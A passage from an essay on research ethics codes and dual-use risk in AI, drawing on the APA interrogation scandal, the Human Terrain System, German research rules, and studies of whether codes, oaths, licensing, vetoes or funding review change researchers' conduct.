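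The more troubling weakness is that the person who decides is often the person who most wants the project to continue. Becker made a similar complaint about the ACM code. A local committee provides an outside opinion, but only if someone asks. Institutions could require researchers to consult the committee about serious risks and still let the researchers make the final decision. The Max Planck Society comes close to this, asking researchers to inform its committee before work with such risks begins.

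The system largely doesn't cover companies. The DFG and the Leopoldina wrote their recommendations mainly for publicly funded research. They believe the principles of personal responsibility and risk analysis also apply to researchers in industry, but note that employment law changes the advice on conducting research and consulting ethics committees. A professor can usually drop a project after an ethics committee votes against it, but a company employee who did so might be refusing an instruction. Even describing the project to an outside committee might break a confidentiality rule.

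More than 150 organisations had named contact persons for security-relevant research by 2024, but Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert mention only one industry association among them. Industry participation matters more for AI than for many other sciences, because companies build the most capable models. The DFG can make responsible conduct a condition of its grants, but that condition doesn't apply to companies that pay for their own research.

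### The test cases under the German rules

If the group that invented the training method worked at a Max Planck institute, it would have to consider misuse before and during the project. Once its models became noticeably better at finding software flaws, it should document the danger, inform the ethics committee and reconsider what to publish. It could not excuse itself by saying the work was basic research.

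The project might still fall outside the definition of research of concern, because an attacker would first have to use the method to train a model. The word "directly" tends to exclude general methods, as does the "direct path" test at NeurIPS. The duty to analyse and reduce risks is broader than this definition, so it would still apply to the group. However, the group would have to work out for itself which abilities to test, unless its committee included someone who knew.

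The general layer is most helpful in the case of the toxic molecules, because the Hague guidelines might not cover a programmer on the team. At a Max Planck institute, chemists and programmers would have the same general duties, and the chemists' code could add detail. The team could probably justify a small experiment as a warning, since its purpose would be to counter a danger. They would still need to decide beforehand whether to publish the molecules, the model or only a description of what they had done.

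The German rules would also allow researchers to attack a candidate standard such as HAWK. The DFG and Leopoldina note that researchers often break encryption to improve cybersecurity. If the attack worked on a cipher in everyday use, a Max Planck team could delay publication and tell only the people able to repair the damage. The rules would discourage keeping the attack secret indefinitely, but they set no deadline and don't specify whom to warn. A code specific to cryptography could set a deadline and specify whom to warn.

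None of this would apply to Anthropic, whose researchers found the actual attack. A Max Planck cryptographer who advised the company should still follow the society's rules, but could not require anyone else there to do so.

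## Military and intelligence work in the codes of psychologists and anthropologists

People whose main employer is an army find it harder to follow a scientific society's rules. American psychologists and anthropologists faced this problem after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the US government wanted psychologists to help with interrogations and anthropologists to explain local societies to soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan. Both professions already had detailed codes. The disputes that followed were about how a whole discipline's knowledge of people was used, rather than about any single finding.

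### An exception for orders

The American Psychological Association (APA) adopted its *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* in August 2002. The code has five general principles, which are ideals, and more than a hundred enforceable standards. Under Standard 1.02, psychologists who faced a conflict between the code and the law had to make their commitment to the code known and try to resolve the conflict. If they failed, the 2002 version allowed them to obey the law. The same applied to regulations and "other governing legal authority", which the APA took to cover military orders. Critics called this a "Nuremberg defence", after the Nazi defendants who argued that they had only followed orders.

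Under Standard 1.02, an order from a military employer could justify breaking the code, whereas AAAI's principle 2.3 allows people to break an employer's rule if they have a compelling ethical reason.

In November 2014 the APA hired a law firm to investigate whether it had colluded with the government over interrogations. Hoffman, Carter and colleagues (2015), in *Independent Review Relating to APA Ethics Guidelines, National Security Interrogations, and Torture*, traced the exception to more ordinary problems. Courts were ordering therapists to hand over patients' records, often in child custody cases, and a therapist who refused could be held in contempt. Military and prison psychologists received similar orders and risked a court martial or the loss of their jobs if they refused. The drafters proposed the new wording in October 2000, nearly a year before the September 11 attacks.

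The exception was reasonable for patients' records, where obeying an order usually means someone loses their privacy. But the drafters put no limit on how much harm an order could involve. They had discussed the Nuremberg defence when revising a neighbouring standard on employers' demands, yet Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that anyone raised it for Standard 1.02. In February 2002 a military psychologist asked whether the code covered advising interrogators who wanted to "break down" a suspect. The chair of the drafting group replied that specific guidance was "beyond the scope of the code".

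The code's introduction limited obedience to what was consistent with basic human rights, but the introduction was not binding. In August 2005 the APA's council, which represents the members, asked the ethics committee to consider adding that limit to the standard itself. The committee declined, and the council got the amendment only in February 2010, after setting a deadline. Physicians for Human Rights had campaigned for a change since 2006, according to its *American Psychological Association Closes Loophole in Ethics Code*.

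| Version of Standard 1.02 | Authorities covered | If the psychologist could not resolve the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2002 | Law | No explicit permission to put the law first |
| 2002 | Law, regulations, "other governing legal authority" | The psychologist could obey the authority |
| 2010 | As in 2002 | No permission to obey, and no use of the standard "to justify or defend violating human rights" |

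### What the 2005 task force left open

In November 2004 the *New York Times* reported on a leaked Red Cross document alleging that psychologists at the Guantánamo Bay detention camp had taken part in coercion "tantamount to torture". The APA set up a task force, which met for three days in June 2005 and produced twelve guidelines. It concluded that psychologists could ethically advise on interrogations but must have nothing to do with torture or cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, and should try to keep interrogations "safe, legal, ethical, and effective". The APA's board declared an emergency and adopted the guidelines as policy within a week, although the council was due to meet about six weeks later.

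The ban on torture was weaker than it looked because the US Justice Department had defined torture so narrowly that physical pain counted only if it matched the pain of organ failure or death. Newspapers had already reported this definition. Michael Wessells, a task force member who worked with children in war zones, wanted to rely on the Geneva Conventions instead. Members from the Defense Department replied that they could not endorse a position that went beyond US law.

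Wessells also wanted the guidelines to address particular techniques, such as sleep deprivation and stress positions. An early draft would have barred psychologists from advising on techniques that cause psychological distress, except for a legitimate purpose such as preventing violence. Morgan Banks, an army psychologist on the task force, handwrote a replacement. Under his version, psychologists only had to be "mindful" that a detainee might have done nothing wrong and might know nothing useful.

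Wessells accepted the guidelines because Stephen Behnke, the APA's ethics director, promised a casebook of examples within about six months. When the APA had done no work on it by then, Wessells resigned from the task force. Behnke produced a 30-page document in 2011, six years after psychologists at Guantánamo had needed the examples.

The APA's general principles already included a promise to "take care to do no harm". The task force's report left out that sentence and quoted the next one, about safeguarding people's welfare and rights. Behnke told the investigators that he could not recall why and did not think it mattered much. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that he had left it out on purpose, because the military members did not want to rule out harm in every interrogation.

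The members disagreed about what counted as harm, so quoting the sentence would not have settled the matter. Some of the military psychologists thought that pain and distress were not always harm. Banks told the investigators that hanging a detainee upside down from the ceiling would be unsafe, but that making one hold a push-up position might be acceptable. Other psychologists argued that harm to one detainee had to be weighed against the lives that information might save. Psychologists with any of these views could still claim to do no harm, at least on balance.

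Banks and Behnke argued that psychologists protected detainees, because they could notice when an interrogator was becoming abusive and step in. A psychologist with no other job might have done this well. The task force could have limited psychologists to that role, but in the guidelines it also expected them to help make interrogations effective. Someone who is partly responsible for getting answers has a reason to let the interrogator continue.

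### How the APA made its policy

According to Hoffman and colleagues, APA officials colluded with Defense Department officials to keep the guidelines no stricter than the department's own. Six of the ten task force members had ties to the department, although about 70% of the 111 nominees came from outside the military and government. The chair, one of the other four, had no vote, which left three independent voting members. Russ Newman, a senior APA official, spoke at the meeting with an undisclosed conflict of interest, since he was married to the psychologist who led interrogation support at Guantánamo.

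The collaboration lasted for years. Behnke regularly asked Banks to approve the APA's statements before it issued them, and from 2006 he taught ethics on the army's interrogation course. He told his supervisor about the teaching but did not tell the APA's board.

The investigators thought the APA's main motive was to please the department, which was one of the largest employers of psychologists and gave them many millions of dollars in grants and contracts. In the 1990s it had also trained about ten psychologists to prescribe psychiatric drugs, which helped the profession compete with psychiatrists. In 2005 the department was deciding how far each profession could take part in interrogations. Its 2006 instruction gave psychologists priority, and the official who issued it said the APA's "clear support" had influenced the decision.

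Hoffman and colleagues found that APA officials had strong reasons to suspect that abuse was continuing and chose not to ask. They did not conclude that the officials definitely knew about it or intended to support torture, and they found no specific contract or grant behind the policy. A professional society can evidently lose its independence without a bribe if enough of its members' jobs depend on one institution.

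The APA showed the same reluctance in handling ethics complaints. Its ethics office normally read the documents the two sides sent and interviewed nobody. It kept one complaint about a Guantánamo psychologist at the preliminary stage for six years before closing it. Another complaint concerned James Mitchell, a CIA contractor who later described on television how he had waterboarded detainees. Staff found three members with that name and did not check whether one of them was the contractor. The contractor was one of the three, and he resigned nine months later, so the APA could no longer expel him.

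### The objections to the Hoffman report

Several people criticised in the report reject its conclusions. The Society for Military Psychology, an APA division that is itself a party to the dispute, collects their replies on a web page titled *Hoffman Report*. Banks, Newman and two other military psychologists called the report a "rhetoric-laden prosecutorial brief". Their most substantial complaint was that it omitted "very restrictive" Defense Department guidelines already in force in 2005. If those guidelines were as strict as the four psychologists claim, copying them did less damage than the report suggests.

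But that would not answer the charge about independence, because a society that adopts an employer's rules as its own gives members nothing to appeal to when the employer changes or ignores those rules.

The investigation also had limits, which the investigators acknowledged. They reviewed more than 50,000 documents and interviewed 148 people, but they could not compel witnesses and had no security clearance. Their evidence is therefore much stronger on what APA officials wrote to one another than on what happened inside the Defense Department. In 2016 the APA rehired Hoffman to consider the objections to his own report. Former chairs of its ethics committee complained of a possible conflict of interest. Their concern was reasonable, because someone else could have assessed the objections more credibly.

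Behnke joined the four critics in suing Hoffman and the APA for defamation. According to Psychotherapy Notes' *Lawsuit accuses APA of defamation over torture report*, they allege that Hoffman worked with the APA's longtime opponents and that the APA used the five as scapegoats. In *Banks v. Hoffman* (2025), the District of Columbia Court of Appeals upheld a local law that restricts evidence gathering in certain suits over public speech, and returned the remaining issues to a smaller panel of judges. It did not address whether the report was accurate.

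The APA acted on the report within weeks. Psychiatric News reported that Nadine Kaslow, a former APA president, apologised for the association "not listening to the critics". In August 2015 the council voted 157 to 1 to ban psychologists from taking part in national security interrogations. A year later, after consulting members on wording that would make the ban enforceable, the APA amended its standard on avoiding harm.

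The ban is much easier to apply than "do no harm", because a psychologist only has to know whether an interrogation concerns national security. Its defenders add that it brought psychologists into line with other major health professions (*Attacks on Hoffman Report from Military Psychologists Obfuscate Detainee Abuse*, TRANSCEND Media Service). Military psychologists object that it keeps their colleagues from helping to prevent attacks. It also excludes psychologists who might have stopped an abusive interrogator, which is a real loss, though a smaller one if the pressure to get answers would often have kept psychologists quiet.

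### Anthropologists and the Human Terrain System

Anthropologists had argued about secret work for much longer. According to *Human Terrain Systems Report from the Am. Anth Association*, a university blog post, Franz Boas criticised American archaeologists who spied for the US Navy in Central America during the First World War. Around 1970, Eric Wolf and Joseph Jorgensen made similar criticisms of anthropologists working in Thailand. In 1971 the American Anthropological Association adopted principles that put the people studied first and barred members from doing secret research or giving governments secret reports. A 1990 revision dropped the outright ban on secrecy.

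The US Army's Human Terrain System revived the argument by placing anthropologists and other social scientists with combat units to advise commanders on the local population. Its leaders said its data were unclassified, but its deputy director acknowledged that a brigade's plans were classified, which restricted what staff could write about them.

On 31 October 2007 the executive board of the American Anthropological Association (2007) published its disapproval. Much of its reasoning was about informed consent. The association's code requires that people agree voluntarily to take part in research and know who is studying them. If an anthropologist arrives in a village with an armed patrol and asks which families are related, the villagers may take the anthropologist for a soldier. They also may not feel free to refuse, so their agreement to talk would show little about what they want.

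The board also worried about how the army would use the answers. Members have a duty not to harm the people they study, but a commander could use a map of family ties to choose targets, perhaps months after the anthropologist had left. The anthropologist would also owe duties to the unit, which might conflict with duties to the villagers. The board thus read "do no harm" as covering harm that others later do with the research. ACM members have to work out for themselves whether their "Avoid harm" principle covers such harm.

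The board's last concern was that if people abroad came to associate anthropology with the US military, they might attack anthropologists who had nothing to do with the programme, or the people those anthropologists were studying. Of the board's concerns, this is the closest to a cross-cutting harm. A review of a single project would not have revealed the danger, because it came from the reputation of the whole field.

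Supporters of the programme believed that it saved lives. For example, a social scientist might show a commander that job training for widows would calm a district better than a raid, and some villagers would then be better off for having talked. But a benefit to the district would not mean that any particular villager had agreed to take part, and the army could still use the same notes to choose a target. The board preferred that anthropologists influence policy by publishing what they knew.

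Critics found the board's statement hasty and political. Chris (2007), in *An Anthropologist Responds*, objected that the board had not studied the programme systematically and had relied on second-hand information. CNAS's *Anthro vs. the Army* (2007) attributed the association's scepticism to opposition to the Iraq War. The board had admitted that it had not made a systematic study, and it invited the second criticism by describing the war as "a denial of human rights". It did not need that passage, because free consent would be equally hard to get while travelling with soldiers in a war that everyone thought just.

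The American Anthropological Association had appointed a commission in November 2005, nearly a year before the first team went into the field. The commission's remit included the roles that anthropologists had in security and intelligence agencies, according to the association's *CEAUSSIC Report to AAA Executive Board* (2007). The commission's first report, in November 2007, neither endorsed nor opposed such work in general.

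In December 2009 the commission reported on the Human Terrain System itself and was much more critical. It objected that military missions determined the research, that nobody outside the program reviewed it, and that it served a counterinsurgency campaign in a setting where people might feel coerced. Under this combination of conditions, the commission wrote, the work could "no longer be considered a legitimate professional exercise of anthropology".

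This approach avoided two weaknesses of the psychologists' guidelines. The commission did not have to approve or condemn all military work, and it described the unacceptable conditions specifically enough that members could recognise them in other programmes. But its conclusion applied only to anthropologists, so the army could still hire other social scientists.

### Where AI research differs

AI researchers who work for armies or defence companies could face the same conflict between a code and an order. AAAI's principle 2.3 would guide them better than the psychologists' 2002 standard, but they would have to decide for themselves whether their reason for disobeying was "compelling". A limit like the one the APA added in 2010 would at least make clear that no order excuses a violation of human rights.

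The APA's dependence on the Defense Department should also worry AI societies, because many of their members work for a few large companies. A committee writing rules for unreleased models would need people who know those models, just as the APA needed military psychologists. The APA's mistake was to give those psychologists a majority and hide the conflicts of interest. An AI society could let company researchers give evidence, disclose their interests, and leave the vote to others. Governments can also exert pressure, as the Pentagon did when Anthropic limited military uses of its models. *Judge Says Pentagon Illegally Blacklisted Anthropic* (Ahmadi, 2026) reports a ruling in the company's favour.

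The largest difference is that AI researchers usually cannot identify the people they might harm. A psychologist who advises on an interrogation knows which detainee will suffer if the advice is wrong. An anthropologist can ask a villager for consent, or recognise that the villager is not free to give it. The inventors of the hypothetical training method cannot ask for consent, because their victims might be patients at a hospital that criminals attack two years later, using a model that another group trained. Consent cannot protect people who have no contact with the research, so an AI code has to rely on risk assessment.

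The anthropologists' questions do suit some AI projects well. When a clinic records refugees' speech to build a translation model, the people recorded are identifiable, and researchers can ask whether the refugees could refuse without losing treatment and whether a security service might get hold of the recordings.

A ban on taking part would also achieve less in AI. An interrogator who wants a psychologist's judgement about a particular detainee needs a psychologist to cooperate, but an army can use a published method for training AI models without the help of its inventors, who may never learn of it. AI researchers could refuse to adapt the method for weapons, but the general method would already be available.

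Secrecy also has a different effect in AI research than in anthropology. The 1971 ban on secret reports protected the people studied, because they or their defenders could find out what an anthropologist had told a government. If an AI researcher found a way to break a widely used cipher, the same ban would stop them from selling the attack to an intelligence agency, but also from privately warning the people who could fix the cipher. The Max Planck rules suit this case better, because they allow delayed publication but discourage permanent secrecy.

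## Whether codes change conduct, and what would make them bind

Even a well-worded code achieves little if researchers would make the same decisions without it. The most direct test of this in computing is *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave software developers a series of ethical dilemmas and compared the answers of those who had the ACM code with those of developers who did not.

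### An experiment with the ACM code

They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professionals with at least five years' experience. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half learned that the company's culture rested on the ACM code and saw a short version with a link to the full text. The others learned only that it rested on strong ethical standards. Everyone then read eleven short scenarios and, for each, chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure. Most of the scenarios came from programmers' questions on an online forum, on topics such as collecting users' data, reporting problems and being honest with customers.

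The code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers to any vignette. One vignette resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars kept emissions within the legal limits only when it detected an official test. Of the professionals, 21 of the 49 with the code and 21 of the 56 without it were willing to write such software.

The code may still have an effect despite this result. On a vignette about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals with the code picked the same answer, compared with 50% of those without it. Making many comparisons can produce a gap of that size by chance, and the gap was not significant once McNamara and colleagues corrected for this. But with about fifty professionals in each group, the study could also have missed a real effect of moderate size. The control group had also heard about the company's ethical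 standards, so the experiment measured only what the code adds to a general reminder.

A vignette study also records what people say they would do, without the pressure of a deadline or a manager. It can show whether reading a code changes someone's immediate judgement, but not whether years of training with the code would change their habits or whether an engineer would quote it in an argument with a manager. The software topics did not include strangers misusing sound research, so the study is only indirect evidence about dual use.

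McNamara and colleagues adapted their method from a 1998 study of business students, which also found no significant effect. Nobody appears to have directly replicated their study with the ACM code, but other writers have cited the result with more confidence than it deserves. For example, Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, takes it to show that the code has little effect on "day-to-day decision-making", although McNamara and colleagues did not observe day-to-day decisions.

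More encouragingly, nineteen of the students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal when asked whether they recognised any news stories, and none of them was willing to write the cheating software. The other students were significantly more likely to agree to write it. Students who follow the news may differ from their classmates in other ways, so the scandal may not explain their answers. Still, the result gives societies a reason to publish real cases with their codes, as well as invented ones like ACM's story about Quinn.

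### Evidence from companies and from working programmers

Researchers have studied corporate codes for much longer, with mixed results. Schell-Busey's meta-analysis, *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime* (2009), found that codes had a positive and significant effect on ethical decisions and behaviour, as did enforcement and support from top managers. Mittelstadt cites another meta-analysis, which found that the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour, and that codes made a difference only when organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture.

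The two analyses disagree about whether a code works by itself, but they agree that enforcement helps. Much of this research concerns offences such as fraud, bribery and theft, where employees usually know they are breaking a rule. But a researcher who publishes a general training method may not realise anything is wrong. Enforcement can deter people who know they are doing wrong, but it's less useful for people who haven't noticed a danger.

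An experiment with AI engineers comes closer to that problem. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) had about 400 of them write programs that predicted people's mathematical ability from details in a job application. Most were taking a university course in machine learning, and the rest were freelancers. One group worked with representative data. The other three had data that left out some kinds of people, as real data often do. Of these three, one received no help, one received a reminder that algorithms can be biased, and one received the reminder and a plain-language paper on how to correct the bias.

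The reminder made the predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. Engineers who understood the technical paper did reduce bias, but most did not follow its advice, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder. Better data helped more, partly because engineers with good data worked harder.

This study has an advantage over the vignettes because Cowgill and colleagues measured the programs people wrote rather than what they said they would do. But they tested a reminder about bias, not a code of conduct, and bias is easier to measure than the risk of misuse. If the finding carries over to misuse, a duty to assess it needs practical support. The inventors of the hypothetical training method would probably gain more from a ready-made test for hacking skills than from a paragraph telling them to consider the consequences.

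### What security researchers report

Computer security is a useful field for studying the effects of ethical norms, because its researchers study attacks and almost certainly know that others might misuse their work. *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez et al., 2025) examined all 1,154 papers from four leading security conferences in 2024 and found no discussion of ethics in 839 (73%). Of the 315 that did discuss ethics, 270 had a separate ethics section. Only 159 papers discussed how to reduce risks or balance them against benefits.

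Most of the 839 papers presented theory, proofs, better system designs or ways of detecting flaws. Their authors may have thought they had nothing to discuss, as many theorists did when NeurIPS required impact statements in 2020. The conferences recommended discussing ethics where relevant but did not yet require it.

Of the 116 papers that involved human subjects, 102 (88%) discussed ethics, compared with only about 21% of the other papers. Universities commonly require an ethics board to approve research on people, which has probably made researchers used to reporting on ethics. These studies also raise more obvious ethical questions, such as consent, so the requirement may explain only part of the gap.

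Sri Ramulu and colleagues also interviewed 24 security researchers, who wanted to act ethically but differed in which values they considered and how they reached decisions. The interviewees were volunteers who were probably interested in ethics, so other security researchers may think about it less.

Happe and Cito (2025), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, which they have since revised, audited a narrower group of 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 in which the danger is especially clear. Each paper presented an AI system for security testing that carries out attacks on computer networks largely by itself. Anyone who obtained such a system could use it against a victim who had not agreed to a test.

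| What the paper reported | Papers, out of 54 |
|---|---|
| Measures to keep the experiment safe | 49 |
| Recognition of dual use | 31 |
| A separate ethics section | 20 |
| A concrete measure against misuse by others | 8 |

Of the 31 papers that recognised dual use, 24 reported no concrete measures, such as restricting access to the system or giving defenders specific advice, and 15 of those 24 lacked even general advice on defence. The researchers were much more careful to protect their own laboratories than to protect the public.

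Recognising dual use still seems to make some difference. About half of the papers that recognised it offered at least general advice to defenders, compared with 9% of those that did not. Concrete measures appeared in 23% of the papers that recognised dual use and 4% of the others, but in a sample of this size that difference could be due to chance.

Happe and Cito measured what authors reported, which may differ from what they did. In 23 papers the authors did not mention whether they would release their code, and some may have withheld it for safety without saying so. One of the two researchers classified the papers and discussed difficult cases with the other. They also checked the classifications with two language models and reviewed every disagreement.

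Most of the papers predate the ethics rules that six large security conferences adopted for 2026, so the audit can't show whether those rules work. All six conferences can now reject papers over ethics, and one of them, USENIX Security, requires authors to list either their safeguards or the risks they left unaddressed. Happe and Cito doubt that the new rules will close the gap, because authors can meet most of them by describing possible harms. The USENIX rule is an improvement because readers can see what authors chose not to do, but authors could comply fully and still do nothing about misuse.

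Researchers and programmers now hand more of their work to AI agents, and the instructions they write for these agents show which principles they try to put into practice. *Ethics by Configuration* (Gao and Banyongrakkul, 2026) examined 40,079 such instruction files from public software projects and found statements related to ethics in 39.4% of them, though this figure doesn't show whether the agents followed them. Most of the statements concerned accountability, transparency, privacy and reliability. They focused mainly on developers, maintainers and others involved in the project, whereas public ethics frameworks aim to protect users and society. A project can therefore have careful rules for its agents without addressing what strangers might do with the finished software.

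### Why medical codes have more force

Many AI principles resemble those in doctors' codes of ethics. Mittelstadt argues that the resemblance is misleading, because medicine has four things that AI development lacks.

The first is a common aim. Doctors and patients both want the patient to get well, and doctors have a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put the patient's interests first. AI developers in companies have their main duties to shareholders, and the people their systems affect may want something different. The second is a long professional history, in which scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study led to more specific rules. The third is a set of tested ways to turn principles into practice, including ethics committees and reviews of difficult cases. The fourth is accountability. Patients can sue and a medical board can take away a doctor's licence, whereas a member expelled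 from ACM or IEEE can go on working.

Mittelstadt expects that, without these supports, developers will interpret words such as "fairness" as they please. He also points out that a company gives up nothing by signing a vague code and can immediately improve its reputation.

His account explains well why AI codes have been weak, but medicine may be the wrong model for dual use. A doctor's duty is mainly to the patient, whereas in a dual-use case the person receiving the service may be the one who intends harm, such as a poisoner using a molecule generator. AI researchers would therefore need a duty to strangers. Chemists and biologists, who have no patients, have written such duties into their codes. The American psychologists' dispute over interrogations also shows that a licensed profession with a long history and enforceable standards can still fail when a powerful employer wants something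 from it.

Mittelstadt's 2019 article is partly out of date. No unified legal framework for AI existed then, but the European Union has since passed its AI Act.

Mittelstadt recommends licensing the developers of high-risk systems, starting with those for the public sector, such as facial recognition for the police. He also recommends that ethics cover organisations as well as individuals, because developers can do only what their employers allow. The second recommendation suits field-wide harms better. One engineer in a large team may never see the whole system, so a rule that relies on individual conscience would leave nobody responsible for what the team produces.

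### An oath or a licence

Some proposals borrow directly from medicine. In *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here’s What It Should Say*, Suskind (2025) compares AI engineers with medical students who recite "First, do no harm" at the start of their training. Suskind, a surgeon, believes engineers' decisions will shape people's health and thinking just as profoundly.

Experiments suggest that honesty oaths can modestly reduce lying. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, future managers played a game in which they could gain by lying. The share of dishonest messages was 56% without a truth-telling oath and 41% with one, but this overall difference fell just short of statistical significance. The oath worked better against selfish lies than against lies that benefited both players. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports a smaller effect across several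 studies, in one of which the oath increased dishonesty. In *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, moving an honesty declaration from the bottom of a form to the top did not reduce dishonesty.

A researcher who swears to do no harm can break the promise without finding out for years, if ever, whereas a person who swears not to lie knows at once when they break theirs. An oath for AI researchers would probably have to promise something more definite, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release.

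Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, describes licensing in more detail. Engineers would need a licence only to build commercial AI products. A federal board that included members of the public would decide who qualifies and what counts as AI engineering. Engineers who fell below the board's standards could lose their licence or face a malpractice claim, and keeping records of design decisions would make it easier to find out what went wrong.

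Sharma considers the ACM code "threadbare" compared with a standard doctors use, the American manual for diagnosing mental disorders. Thousands of experts worked on that manual for six years, and its publisher has revised it many times. That level of detail would help an engineer who wanted to know what a careful test looks like, but a six-year process would be far too slow for tests of dangerous abilities.

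Critics of licensing argue that established professionals use it to keep out competitors, and Sharma takes this seriously. Medical boards have limited the supply of doctors, and many lack the money and staff to discipline them properly. The proposed remedies are generous funding, an equal number of practising and non-practising board members, and possibly enforcement by a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission. These would reduce the danger, but engineers from the largest companies would still know the most about advanced models and could easily dominate the technical discussion.

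A licence could also be used to close lines of research. A board might decide that responsible engineers do not attack ciphers or publish powerful models openly, and anyone who disagreed would risk their livelihood. The first rule would have forbidden the attack on HAWK, and companies that sell access to closed models would have a commercial reason to support the second.

Sharma avoids most of this danger by leaving academic laboratories and open-source projects outside the licence. Their members are not offering a product to the public, just as a physician who studies new treatments in a laboratory is not practising medicine. The exemption protects free inquiry but leaves many dual-use cases uncovered. The university group could publish its training method without a licence, and nobody could discipline its members for failing to test it. The board could extend the licence to research, but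 each extension would increase its power to suppress research.

A national licence would also not apply to engineers in other countries. In the interview with Gosier, Sharma doubted that the United States would slow AI development unless rival countries agreed to do the same, because companies in China are producing comparably powerful models. An American licence could still make products sold in the United States safer, but a dangerous method published elsewhere would be available to everyone.

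### A veto over how others use the work

A licence gives an engineer some protection for refusing an order, but it doesn't let researchers stop their institution from going ahead without them. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, propose an institutional veto that would let a committee block the transfer or deployment of research if it found a credible risk of military use, surveillance of marginalised groups or violations of international law.

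The committee would act only on triggers defined in advance. Decisions would be collective and open to appeal, and researchers who raised objections would be protected from retaliation. People from the communities most at risk could vote rather than only advise. Sahoo and colleagues think universities could begin by changing their contracts, and funders by attaching conditions to grants, without waiting for a treaty.

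They explain the need for a veto partly with a simple mathematical model. Suppose that *n* people or institutions share responsibility for a decision, and that each additional one has a probability α of coordinating with the rest. The share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is then

αⁿ⁻¹ / *n*

Their default values, α = 0.95 and *n* = 6, give about 0.13, so nearly all responsibility disappears along the chain. They set the share at 1 when there is a veto.

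The formula illustrates a familiar problem, in which everyone can blame someone else. But it isn't evidence that a veto works, because Sahoo and colleagues assumed perfect enforcement and chose the other values themselves. Their better argument is that ethics boards can already stop medical research on people, and such research continues under the boards' supervision.

A medical ethics board can rely on wide agreement that experiments need consent, but there is no such agreement about military work. One committee might block a targeting system because it threatens civilians, and another might approve it because it would help a country defend itself against invasion. A committee could also block useful defensive work only because an army paid for it. Sahoo and colleagues accept that institutions may resist the change and that hostile groups could capture a veto, but better procedures wouldn't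 settle a disagreement about whether the work is wrong.

They exclude inquiry and publication from the veto, which answers much of the worry about academic freedom. But this also means a committee could do nothing about a training method once its inventors had published it. A veto would be more useful for something an institution still controls, such as a trained model or a partnership with a weapons company. Even then, a customer refused by one university might simply go to another, just as the Pentagon turned from Anthropic to a rival supplier.

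### Review before funding

Funders can step in earlier than a licensing board or a veto committee. Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review requires researchers who apply to certain grant programmes to describe the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. A panel of academics from several disciplines discusses the statement with them and may ask for changes. The researchers can receive the money only after they complete the review.

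This design addresses several weaknesses that the evidence shows in codes. Researchers can't ignore the review the way they can ignore a code they have never read. They have to recognise dangers and propose safeguards while they can still change the project. The inventors of the training method might agree to test for hacking skills before publishing, and budget for the test. The Dutch biosecurity code calls for similar screening but has no penalty for skipping it.

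A panel can still miss a danger that the applicants haven't noticed. Sri Ramulu and colleagues describe a case in which an ethics board overlooked a problem even when consulted. Researchers tested whether they could slip flaws into Linux, a widely used operating system, without telling its developers. Reviewers advised them to consult their university's ethics board, which decided that the project was not research on human subjects. A leading security conference accepted the paper, but it was withdrawn after wide criticism. A panel that considers effects on society would have a broader remit than that board, but it would still need members who understood how the software's developers work.

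Funding review can also close lines of research less visibly than a ban. Applicants who expect trouble may avoid a subject, leaving no record of the projects they never proposed. The American restrictions on pathogen research, which caught many tuberculosis projects, show how much research can be affected. A panel could limit the damage by giving written reasons, allowing appeals and asking for safeguards before it considers refusing funding.

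The biggest gap, as with the German grant conditions, is that companies that pay for their own research are not covered. Governments could attach similar conditions to public contracts or subsidised computing power, but a company that needed neither could continue its research without outside review.
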